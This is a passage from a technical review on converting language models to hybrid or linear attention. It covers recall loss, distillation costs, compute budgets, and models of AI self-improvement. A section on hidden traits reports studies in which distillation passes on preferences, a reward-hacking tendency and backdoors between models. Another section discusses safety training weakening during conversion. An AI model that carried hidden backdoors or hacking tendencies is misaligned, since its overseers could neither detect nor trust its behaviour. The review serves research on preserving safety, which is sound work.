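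It also kept the learning rate constant until just before each evaluation and saved the model at that point. It could then lower the rate to get a finished model, test it, and resume from the saved copy if the result wasn't good enough. A laboratory that doesn't know how much repair its model needs could do the same.

The table gives the results in percent. GSM-Symbolic consists of school problems with the names and numbers changed.

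| Test | Qwen3-4B | Its hybrid | MiMo-7B-RL | Its hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 83.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| AIME 2025, best of eight attempts | 80.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Average of all mathematics results | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |

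Raje's hybrids kept 83% and 93% of the original model's average mathematics score, while earlier conversions kept at most 66%. These shares are a fairer comparison than the raw scores, because much of the gap in raw scores comes from the choice of original model. Zebra-Llama-8B, the strongest earlier conversion, averaged 21.6%, less than a third of what Raje's hybrids scored, but the model it was converted from, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 36.0%.

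A control experiment shows that the source of the training text mattered. The group trained three versions of the same partly repaired Qwen3-4B hybrid on 400 million tokens each. The version that learned from its own answers scored 33.3% on AIME 2024. Better-written examples made almost no difference, since the version trained on the original model's answers scored 17.5% and the one trained on text from existing datasets scored 17.1%.

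Scores on MATH-500 levelled off early, but AIME scores were still rising near the end of the 2 billion tokens, so more training would probably have helped. Part of the remaining loss is in reliability. With eight attempts per problem, the MiMo hybrid solved as many AIME 2024 problems as the original model (83.3%), but with one attempt it scored 65.4%, against the original's 73.3%. Differences of a few points mean little, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems and the paper gives two different AIME 2025 scores for the Qwen hybrid, 40.4% and 35.0%.

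The retrieval average also hides a loss. When a 32,000-token text contained several similar facts, the MiMo hybrid found the right one 83.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the original. The hybrid offset this in the average by scoring higher than the original on questions that asked for several facts at once.

The method also works with layers other than Gated DeltaNet. A Qwen hybrid with Mamba-3 layers reached 91.0% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 1 billion tokens of its own answers. Conversions can also recover long reasoning without on-policy training, but Priming, the example Raje and colleagues cite, used 150 billion tokens, 50 times as many as they did, and had softmax attention in half of the layers.

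Lan and colleagues use "on-policy" in a different sense in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, to describe how FlashMorph2 chooses the softmax layers. The resulting hybrid still learns from fixed text. Raje's group kept every fourth softmax layer, so a laboratory could choose the layers with Lan's method and then repair the model with Raje's, though neither group tested the combination. Lan and colleagues' selection method raised RULER scores by an average of 2.4 points over their previous method, so the repair stage probably matters more for reasoning.

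### How later fine-tuning can break recall again

A model that passes the retrieval test after conversion may fail it after the next stage of training. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned converted hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems, a common way to teach reasoning. The table shows how often a 9-billion-parameter HypeNet model found a planted fact after this training. The last column is for a separate copy fine-tuned on ordinary instructions.

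| Length of text in tokens | Before fine-tuning | After worked solutions | After repair | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 64.2% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| 64,000 | 95.8% | 64.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| 128,000 | 72.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% | 88.2% |
| 256,000 | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% | 78.4% |

A laboratory that tested only at 32,000 tokens would have seen an improvement. The fine-tuning also raised the model's MATH-500 score from 17.6% to 39.8%, as intended.

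Zhou's group traces the loss to the structure of worked solutions, in which each step depends mostly on the steps just before it. If each step depended only on the previous one, the training signal for attention between two tokens would shrink exponentially with the distance $\tau$ between them:

$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

The constant $W$ sets how far the signal reaches. Training then adjusts the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a layer attends to, to favour nearby tokens. In the most affected layer of a smaller model, 25 of 32 attention heads shifted towards closer tokens. The formula is a simplification, because real solutions refer back to earlier steps, but the group measured a similar decline in an actual model.

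The repair takes no training. Zhou and colleagues copied the old query and key matrices back into the softmax layers and left everything else as it was after fine-tuning. This recovered part of the lost recall and lowered the MATH-500 score only to 37.6%. Freezing those matrices during fine-tuning worked slightly less well. The repair can also worsen retrieval in a model that hasn't lost any. Training one 5-billion-parameter model on other reasoning examples raised its score on the hardest retrieval test from 75.2% to 91.4%, and restoring its matrices reduced the score to 79.4%.

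Restoring the softmax layers can't fix every failure of recall, because recall also depends on the linear layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied models that had been hybrids from the start. They gave each model eight pairs of words and asked for the partner of one word. The linear layers built the query that a later softmax layer used to look up the answer. When the researchers copied in one linear block's output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave the answer for that other word 97% to 99% of the time. Disabling the first linear layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even with every softmax layer intact.

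Raje's hybrids kept their recall after training on long reasoning, perhaps because their training included retrieval exercises. But the group tested them only up to 32,000 tokens, and Zhou's model lost its recall at 64,000 and beyond. A laboratory should therefore repeat the retrieval test after every later stage of training, at the longest text length the model has to handle.

### Whether reinforcement learning has to be repeated

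A large part of what a migration has to preserve comes from post-training, which for DeepSeek's V3.2 probably cost more than the conversion. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that cost because the model has to attempt a great many problems.

The results of reinforcement learning can be passed on through distillation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes training a separate specialist model for each of six fields, such as mathematics, programming and searching for information with tools. Each specialist started from the same base model, went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and then wrote training examples for the final model. Models trained on these examples scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging the next generation's specialists by on-policy distillation instead.

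*MOPD* (2026) measured how much survives such a merger. A student based on Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote answers in several fields, and each field's specialist scored every token. This closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the student and each specialist. Training was stable only when the specialists and the student had the same origin.

All of these models had the same architecture as their teachers. Raje's MiMo hybrid is the best evidence that distillation can carry the results of reinforcement learning into a new architecture. The original model was trained with reinforcement learning, and the hybrid recovered 93% of its mathematics score without any reinforcement learning of its own. A converted model also shares its origin with the old specialists, which should help if a laboratory wants to use them as teachers.

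A model that starts from random weights lacks that advantage, so its on-policy training might be less stable, even after the off-policy stage it needs first. But Hou and colleagues improved students using teachers from other developers, so a different origin doesn't rule out the method.

A laboratory that only wants to recover the old model's abilities can therefore skip most of the reinforcement learning. In the Qwen team's comparison, on-policy distillation took about a tenth as many GPU-hours as reinforcement learning. If the laboratory wants the new model to surpass the old one, it will have to run reinforcement learning again, but it can reuse the training environments and prompts. DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training its models to use tools, and none of these depend on how a model's attention works.

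### Whether refusals survive

There is much less evidence on how conversion affects safety training. No published study seems to compare a model's refusals before and after an attention conversion, so the available evidence is indirect.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) swapped groups of weights between models with and without safety training to find which ones make a model refuse requests. Those weights were mainly in the feed-forward networks and the middle layers. An attention conversion copies the feed-forward networks unchanged, so refusals may well survive the first step.

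The later steps are riskier because they train all the weights. Distillation keeps the converted model close to the original on the text used for training. Raje's group used web pages, code, mathematics and general instructions. If few of those prompts call for a refusal, the training does little to protect refusals directly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation meant to improve reasoning systematically weakened the students' safety training. Conversions that rely on mathematics prompts may carry a similar risk, although their teacher is the original model, whose refusals the laboratory wants to keep.

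The simplest precaution is to add harmful and borderline requests to the prompts for on-policy distillation, so that the original model also corrects the converted one on those. If the original refuses unreliably, its developers can strengthen it first. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a steering vector to make the teacher refuse harmful requests, then distilled this behaviour into a student. Attacks on two Qwen models trained this way succeeded at most 0.07% of the time across seven safety tests, compared with 0.7% to 4.5% when the teacher had only been instructed to be safe. The researchers applied the training loss only to tokens related to safety, because applying it to the whole vocabulary damaged the models' mathematics and programming. Neither model had a new architecture, so the method is plausible but untested for converted models.

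### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

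Their explanation rests on shared starting weights. Suppose that fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its own weights change by

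$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\delta,\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The second expression is never negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, they respond differently to changes, so the argument no longer holds.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06% after training on neutral numbers. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. When the group trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers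 from neutral ones, it did little better than guessing, so filtering such data by inspection is unlikely to work.

Traits usually transfer much more weakly between unrelated models than between related ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

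*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the two models had in common and counted how often a student's preference exceeded every control student's. The last column gives the typical rise in the preferred animal's probability in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
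| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These students learned from numbers the teacher had written. When students instead learned by on-policy distillation from the teacher's full probabilities, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a starting model no longer gave a consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include a probability for the animal's name, even where the text never mentions it. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

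The size of the effect in a real migration is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of small added matrices. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 13% without them. Still, Tang's group found transfer when training all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters.

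Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the same process can transfer a tendency to hack in a simulated task and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Both results were sensitive to the exact setup.

A converted model can inherit such traits without subliminal learning, because it keeps most of the weights that hold them. Distillation from the original then reinforces whatever the original does. This helps trained behaviour survive, but it also means a laboratory can't rely on a new attention mechanism to remove a backdoor or a bias. A fresh model that learns only from the old model's text is likely to pick up fewer hidden traits, but it may also miss subtle behaviour that the laboratory wanted to keep. Fresh weights offer less protection if the model learns from the old model's full output probabilities. *Defence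 against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can detect and block such traits without harming the task the student is learning, which could help with both converted and fresh models.

Tang's experiments used only transformers, so they don't show what happens when the student uses linear attention. A laboratory could find out at modest cost before a migration by training a harmless preference and a few unusual refusals into a copy of its old model, converting that copy, and checking which remain.

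## Adding up the full bill and deciding when to train from scratch

A published migration ratio usually counts only the conversion that worked. The laboratory also pays to choose the new design, to run attempts that fail, to repeat post-training, to test the result, and to write software that can train and serve the new layers. The full compute bill is

$$C_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{n\cdot 6N_pD_p}_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{failed}}+\underbrace{6NR}_{\text{conversion}}+C_{\text{post}}+C_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{software}}$$

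Here the laboratory tries $n$ candidate designs, training each on $D_p$ tokens in a trial model with $N_p$ parameters. $N$ is the full model's active parameter count, and $R$ is the number of tokens the repair takes. The calendar time is

$$T=\frac{C_{\text{total}}}{G\,s}+T_{\text{wait}}$$

where $G$ chips each perform $s$ FLOP a day. $T_{\text{wait}}$ is time that extra chips would not shorten, such as writing code or waiting for reinforcement learning to go through its steps in order.

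### Search and software

Developers usually compare candidate designs in smaller models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a typical comparison in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, a variant with finer control over what it forgets, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points, so the developers adopted it.

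The Korean company Upstage tested its newest design in a trial model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the new design reached 55% on MMLU after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. Together, the two runs took at least $5.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, slightly more than Zhipu needed to adapt GLM-5 itself on 20 billion tokens.

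Small trials can also miss the best design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A laboratory that tests only small models might reject a design whose advantage grows with scale, so it needs some larger trials too.

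New software mostly requires engineers' time. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the model's attention layers keep several kinds of cache, which differ in size and in their rules for discarding entries. Standard serving software is built for only one kind, so DeepSeek designed its own cache layout. Slow software also makes every training run longer. Han and colleagues raised training speed by 77% for their smaller linear-attention model and 57% for the larger one, mainly by writing faster routines and using the memory those routines saved.

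### A worked estimate

Take a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, its training took $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose the laboratory has 4,096 H100 chips and runs them at the speed Ettinger and colleagues achieved, which gives the whole cluster about $1.33\times10^{23}$ FLOP a day. A mixture-of-experts model may well run slower, but at that speed the original training took 45 days and cost about $8.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

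In the low case, the laboratory adds a kind of sparse attention that others have already tested. In the high case, it replaces most of the attention with a linear layer it has just invented.

| Term | Low-case assumption | High-case assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5 designs, 1 billion active parameters, 210 billion tokens each | 20 designs, 3 billion active parameters, 500 billion tokens each | Low: Upstage's trial size, guessed number of designs. High: guess |
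| Failed conversions | 4 trials on a 9-billion-parameter model, 190 billion tokens each | The same, plus 2 full-size attempts abandoned after 500 billion tokens each | Trials: Zhipu's for GLM-5. Full-size failures: guess |
| Successful conversion | 23 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens, then 150 billion on longer texts | Low: GLM-5. High: Ant Group's larger Ring model and its predecessor |
| Post-training | 1% of the original compute | 10% of the original compute | Low: distillation at a tenth of the high figure. High: DeepSeek-V3.2 |
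| Evaluation | 10 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | Guess |
| Software tests | None | 1% of the original compute | Guess |

The 150 billion tokens come from *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the original training of the Ling models that Han's team later converted. Evaluation takes only forward passes, at $2N$ FLOP per token. The formulas then give:

| Term | Low case, FLOP | Low case, days | High case, FLOP | High case, days |
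|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | $0.6\times10^{22}$ | 0.05 | $1.8\times10^{23}$ | 1.4 |
| Failed conversions | $4.1\times10^{22}$ | 0.3 | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | 2.6 |
| Successful conversion | $0.7\times10^{22}$ | 0.05 | $3.5\times10^{23}$ | 2.6 |
| Post-training | $6.0\times10^{22}$ | 0.45 | $6.0\times10^{23}$ | 4.5 |
| Evaluation | $0.1\times10^{22}$ | 0.01 | $0.2\times10^{23}$ | 0.2 |
| Software tests | 0 | 0 | $0.6\times10^{23}$ | 0.5 |
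| Total | $1.2\times10^{23}$ | 0.9 | $1.5\times10^{24}$ | 11.6 |
| Share of original training | 1.9% | | 26% | |

Post-training is the largest item in both cases, at about half of the low total and two fifths of the high one. The successful conversion run makes up only 6% of the low total. In the low case, a laboratory that published only that run would report a migration ratio of 0.1%, about a seventeenth of the ratio calculated from the total. In the high case, it would report 6% instead of 26%.

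The cluster would be busy for less than a day in the low case and 11.6 days in the high case, or about 18 days if the new layers trained at the speed of Han's larger model before its software improved. The project would take much longer. As a guess, $T_{\text{wait}}$ is four weeks in the low case and four months in the high case. Ten engineers working for four months at an assumed $40,000 each per month would cost $1.6 million, while the compute would cost about $2.3 million.

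### How far past the old model a fresh run pays off

Training the new architecture from scratch also requires search, post-training, evaluation and software. The laboratory avoids only the failed and successful conversions, which take between $4.8\times10^{22}$ and $6.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP in this example. It must instead do a full pre-training run, which takes $3.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or 6 to 80 times as much, even with the 35% saving in tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured. A fresh run can therefore be worthwhile only if the laboratory wants to go well beyond the old model.

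Suppose the old model has learned from $D_0$ tokens. In a fresh run, each token is worth $g$ of the old ones, because the architecture, the data and the training method have all improved. The converted model first needs $R$ tokens of repair, which teach it nothing new. After that, each further token is worth $h$ old ones. If both models have the same size and train on $M$ tokens, the fresh model is ahead when

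$$gM>D_0+h(M-R)$$

Solving for $M$ gives the break-even point, provided $g$ is larger than $h$:

$$M^*=\frac{D_0-hR}{g-h}$$

At this point both models are as good as the old design would have been after $gM^*$ tokens. Conversion is cheaper if the target is lower than this, and training from scratch is cheaper if it is higher. The table gives $M^*$ in trillions of tokens for the example model, with $D_0$ at 20 trillion and $R$ at 1 trillion.

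| Value of a token in the fresh run ($g$) | $h=1$ | $h=1.25$ | $h=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38 | 75 | never |
| 2 | 19 | 25 | 37 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 15 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

For example, with $g=2.5$ and $h=1.5$, the fresh run takes less compute once the laboratory plans to train on more than 18.5 trillion further tokens. Training on that many tokens takes $5.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or 42 days on the cluster, and the resulting model would match the old design trained on 46 trillion tokens.

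The cost of the repair hardly affects this decision. If the repair took 23 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the break-even in the example would move only from 18.5 to 20 trillion. The gap between $g$ and $h$ matters far more. If a converted model learns as fast as a fresh one, it keeps its head start, and training from scratch never becomes the better choice, however long training continues.

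The estimate of $g$ depends heavily on how the laboratory measures it. In Upstage's trials, switching to linear attention and dropping position encoding cut the tokens needed for a given loss by 17%. Three smaller changes cut them by 3%, 1.5% and 1%. Compounded, these savings give $g=1.28$. The MMLU result from the same trials gives 3.2, and a similar comparison on HellaSwag gives 1.8. If $h$ is 1, the break-even is 68 trillion tokens using the loss estimate of $g$ and 9 trillion using the MMLU estimate.

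The formula also assumes that both models have the same number of active parameters. If the numbers differ, the laboratory has to compare FLOP instead of tokens. A larger fresh model uses more compute per token, but it can reach a quality that a model of the old size could not reach with any amount of text, because the $A/N^\alpha$ term in the scaling law shrinks only when the model grows.

### Direct comparisons of inherited and random weights

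The value of $h$ is the hardest to estimate. No published experiment seems to have converted a large model's attention, trained the same architecture from random weights on the same data, and followed both until they reached the same quality.

Upstage came closest with Solar Open 2, copying 5.69 billion of its 250 billion parameters (2.3%) from the company's previous model. It could reuse the embeddings, the output head, much of the attention and one shared expert in each layer. Nearly all the other parameters were in the routed experts, which the router chooses among. Upstage was increasing their number from 128 to 320 and gave them random weights, since copying old experts to fill the gap might have left them too similar.

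The company tested the effect in a model of 200 billion parameters, changing only the starting weights. The model reached a loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens with the copied weights and after 21.5 billion with random weights. The advantage of copying was still growing. With random weights, the model needed 1.15 times as many tokens to reach a loss of 2.6 and 1.7 times as many to reach 1.8.

This comparison covers less than 0.2% of the 12 trillion tokens in the final training. If the saving stays at 9 billion tokens, it amounts to less than 0.1% of the run. Such head starts can fade, since models trained from random weights caught up with the Allen Institute's upcycled model and overtook OpenAI Five. Neither case involved an attention conversion, but both are consistent with $h$ being lower than $g$.

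### Recent designs that started from random weights

DeepSeek made V3.2 by converting an existing model, then trained its next three large models from scratch. The compute estimates in the table use the $6ND$ rule. The V3.2 estimate includes the conversion but not the additional training for V3.1.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, converted | 37 billion | 15.7 trillion | $3.5\times10^{24}$ |
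| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | $9.7\times10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | $4.3\times10^{24}$ |

V4-Flash used about 30% less compute than V3.2, but its base model scored higher on most tests, including MMLU-Pro (68.3 against 65.5). DeepSeek credits the combination of the architecture, better data and improved training.

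A conversion could not easily have included all of these changes. V4 has a different number of parameters and new kinds of attention. It also quadruples the width of the path that carries information between layers and uses a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. However, V4 kept the old vocabulary size, and its training included a small conversion. The Flash model trained with full attention for its first trillion tokens, before DeepSeek introduced sparse attention.

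*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) dropped that stage and used sparse attention from the beginning. The model also learned from images throughout pre-training, and only the first half of its layers has to process most of a prompt. DeepSeek found its base model comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming. By the estimate above, it used less than half the training compute of V4-Pro.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, differs even more from its predecessor, Kimi K2. K2 has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active (*Kimi K2*, 2025). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and uses new attention and new connections between layers (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot reports that the new architecture, training method and data together made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient. The change in size alone probably ruled out simply converting K2's attention.

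*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) lists K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 among the hybrids that needed full pre-training, but gives no reasons for the developers' choice. Upstage's team goes further, writing that as far as they know, every recent large hybrid was pre-trained from scratch. But Ant Group's converted models are exceptions, including the trillion-parameter one that Li and colleagues describe.

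Training from scratch also allows a new tokenizer. The tokenizer in *Motif 3* (2026) can merge several words into one token. The model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens of text that other tokenizers would have split into more than 15 trillion, so it needed at least a sixth fewer steps to process the same text.

### How much progress comes from architecture

Better data, optimisers and post-training can improve a model without changing its architecture, so a laboratory needs to migrate only to gain the progress that comes from new designs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from new designs. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and extrapolated the results to the compute of large models in 2023. Together, the improvements they considered cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3,360.

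Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360}\approx 72\%$$

Another factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and training text, which involves no new architecture. The remaining improvements, such as mixture-of-experts layers and new ways of encoding position, contribute a factor of 2.6. Architecture therefore accounts for at most 42% of the measured gain after the move to transformers ($\ln 2.6/\ln(3.7\times2.6)$).

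These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The study also did not test the effect of better data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs and public text collections from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, recipes account for about 35% of the combined gain, and that share includes optimisers and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture.

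Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), doubts that data matters quite so much. Some of its apparent advantage arises because OpenAI trained GPT-2 by repeating a small collection of text many times. Gundlach estimates the gain from data quality alone at 2 to 4 times. He also analysed a public competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the data held constant, efficiency improved by about 1.6 times a year, and small architectural changes contributed the most. Some of these tricks may not work in larger models.

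All three estimates measure compute efficiency, so they leave out much of the reason for adopting a new architecture. Patel and Han point out that sparse attention and mixture-of-experts layers matter mainly because they make larger models and longer texts practical. Their experiments used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP per run, far too little to show this benefit. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

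Better data can be a reason to train from scratch, even though using it requires no migration. In Patel and Han's experiments, data improvements multiplied efficiency by 1.51 a year, largely regardless of the model design. After two years at that rate, each new token is worth 2.28 old ones, so the example model's 20 trillion tokens equal 8.8 trillion new ones. Suppose the new architecture multiplies efficiency by a further 1.28, the figure Upstage measured by loss, and the converted model benefits from the better data but not from the faster learning. Then $h$ is 2.28 and $g$ is 2.92, and the break-even falls from 68 to 28 trillion tokens. The fall would probably be smaller for a model of this size, since Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less in large models.

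## How retraining time enters models of self-improving AI

AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors. A better model can do more of that research, which brings the next model sooner. If this loop kept accelerating progress without additional hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list long training runs among four obstacles to it.

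The retraining objection to rapid self-improvement is that a better design can't contribute to research until a laboratory has turned it into a working model. If that takes three months of training, at most four generations are possible in a year, even if AI researchers produce each design in an afternoon. The pace of improvement depends on the cycle time, which is the whole interval between finding an improvement and using it in a successor that does research. Moving learned capabilities into a new architecture with little compute shortens the training part of the cycle.

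### What a fixed cycle time rules out

Many mathematical models of self-improvement have no cycle time, because they treat progress as continuous. If capability $A$ starts at 1 and grows according to $dA/dt=A^2$, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. Few researchers take the infinity literally. The model must stop applying by that point, but it still implies extremely fast progress before then.

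Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces the continuous growth with steps, one for each trip round the loop:

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+A_n^2$$

Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Each of these numbers is finite, so if every step takes the same time, capability is finite at every date. It can reach infinity only if the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on shorten quickly enough, since they add up to 2, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Ord thinks the cycle time will probably reach a minimum. If each generation then improves on the last by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential, though perhaps very steep.

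A delay has the same effect in a continuous model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, assume that an improvement takes a time $D$ to reach the AI workforce:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(kA(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ measures how much extra research labour helps, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ and $k$ set the scale. Over any period of length $D$, earlier progress fixes the size of the workforce, so growth in that period is finite. With $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, the model reaches infinity in 16.65 months without a delay, but never reaches it with a delay of three months.

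Growth in the delayed model is still very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of $A$ doubles every $D\ln 2/\ln(\lambda/\beta)$, or about 6.4 months. A system that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold 6.4 months later and ten-thousandfold after another 6.4. With a delay of one month, each step would take 2.1 months. A fixed training time therefore limits how many generations fit into a given period, but not how much better each can be. Retraining time rules out infinite progress, which few people expected, but does not by itself make progress slow.

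### Spending efficiency on shorter training

Training time need not stay fixed either. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that a laboratory can use a more efficient training method to shorten training as well as to make the model more capable. If efficiency rises 30-fold, the laboratory can cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model.

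Suppose each run takes $k$ times as long as the one before, with $k$ below 1. If the first run takes $T_1$, then all later runs together with it take

$$T_1(1+k+k^2+\dots)=\frac{T_1}{1-k}$$

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes $k$ times as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months when $k$ is 0.9, and into 8 months when $k$ is 0.75. These totals don't include the time needed to invent each improvement.

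A floor on training time removes the infinity but may take effect too late to matter much. With $k=0.9$ and a floor of five days, the runs shrink for about 18 months before they reach the floor, and by then the laboratory has trained 24 models. A harder problem is that there may not be enough efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson concede that keeping progress accelerating might use up all of them.

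In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much shortening training runs would slow the acceleration of software progress. The estimate starts from the rough figure that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles.

Training time also counts toward the cycle. If research takes nine months and training takes three, the full cycle takes twelve. After five software doublings, research takes four and a half months but training still takes three, so the cycle takes seven and a half. To halve the cycle to six months, the laboratory must also halve the training time. It can do this with one more doubling of training efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings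 instead of five.

A little calculus shows what the extra doubling costs in time. Let $S$ be the level of software, starting at 1, and let $n$ be the number of doublings needed to double the pace. If $\gamma_0$ is the initial growth rate and $D_0$ the initial doubling time, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\gamma_0\,S^{1+1/n},\qquad T_\infty=\frac{n}{\gamma_0}=\frac{n\,D_0}{\ln 2}$$

where $T_\infty$ is the time at which software reaches infinity. Raising $n$ from 5 to 6 makes this 20% longer, which is Davidson's estimate of the delay. In an aggressive scenario where a single doubling of software would double the pace, retraining raises the number from one to two and the time doubles. Retraining thus slows the most extreme scenarios most.

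Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the same adjustment to a larger simulation. They ran it many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random. At least three years of progress at recent rates occurred within one year in 56% of runs without the adjustment and 57% with it. Ten years of progress occurred within one year in 17% of runs without the adjustment and 19% with it.

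Retraining did not slow progress in these results partly because the adjustment works in both directions. When software progress slows over time, the laboratory can let its training runs get longer again, so progress slows less. The simulation also tests only how retraining changes the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden had already included training time in their estimate of the initial speed, which they used in both versions. The small difference between the versions therefore doesn't mean that retraining has little effect on the speed of progress.

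The figure of five doublings comes from

$$\frac1n=p\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and $p$ allows for the lower value of research done in parallel. With $r=2.5$ and $p=0.3$, $n$ is 5.6. But 2.5 is roughly the median only among cases in which progress accelerates. With the overall median of $r=1.2$, $n$ would be 20, and one more doubling would hardly matter because there would be little acceleration to slow.

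### Starting with a 100-day training run

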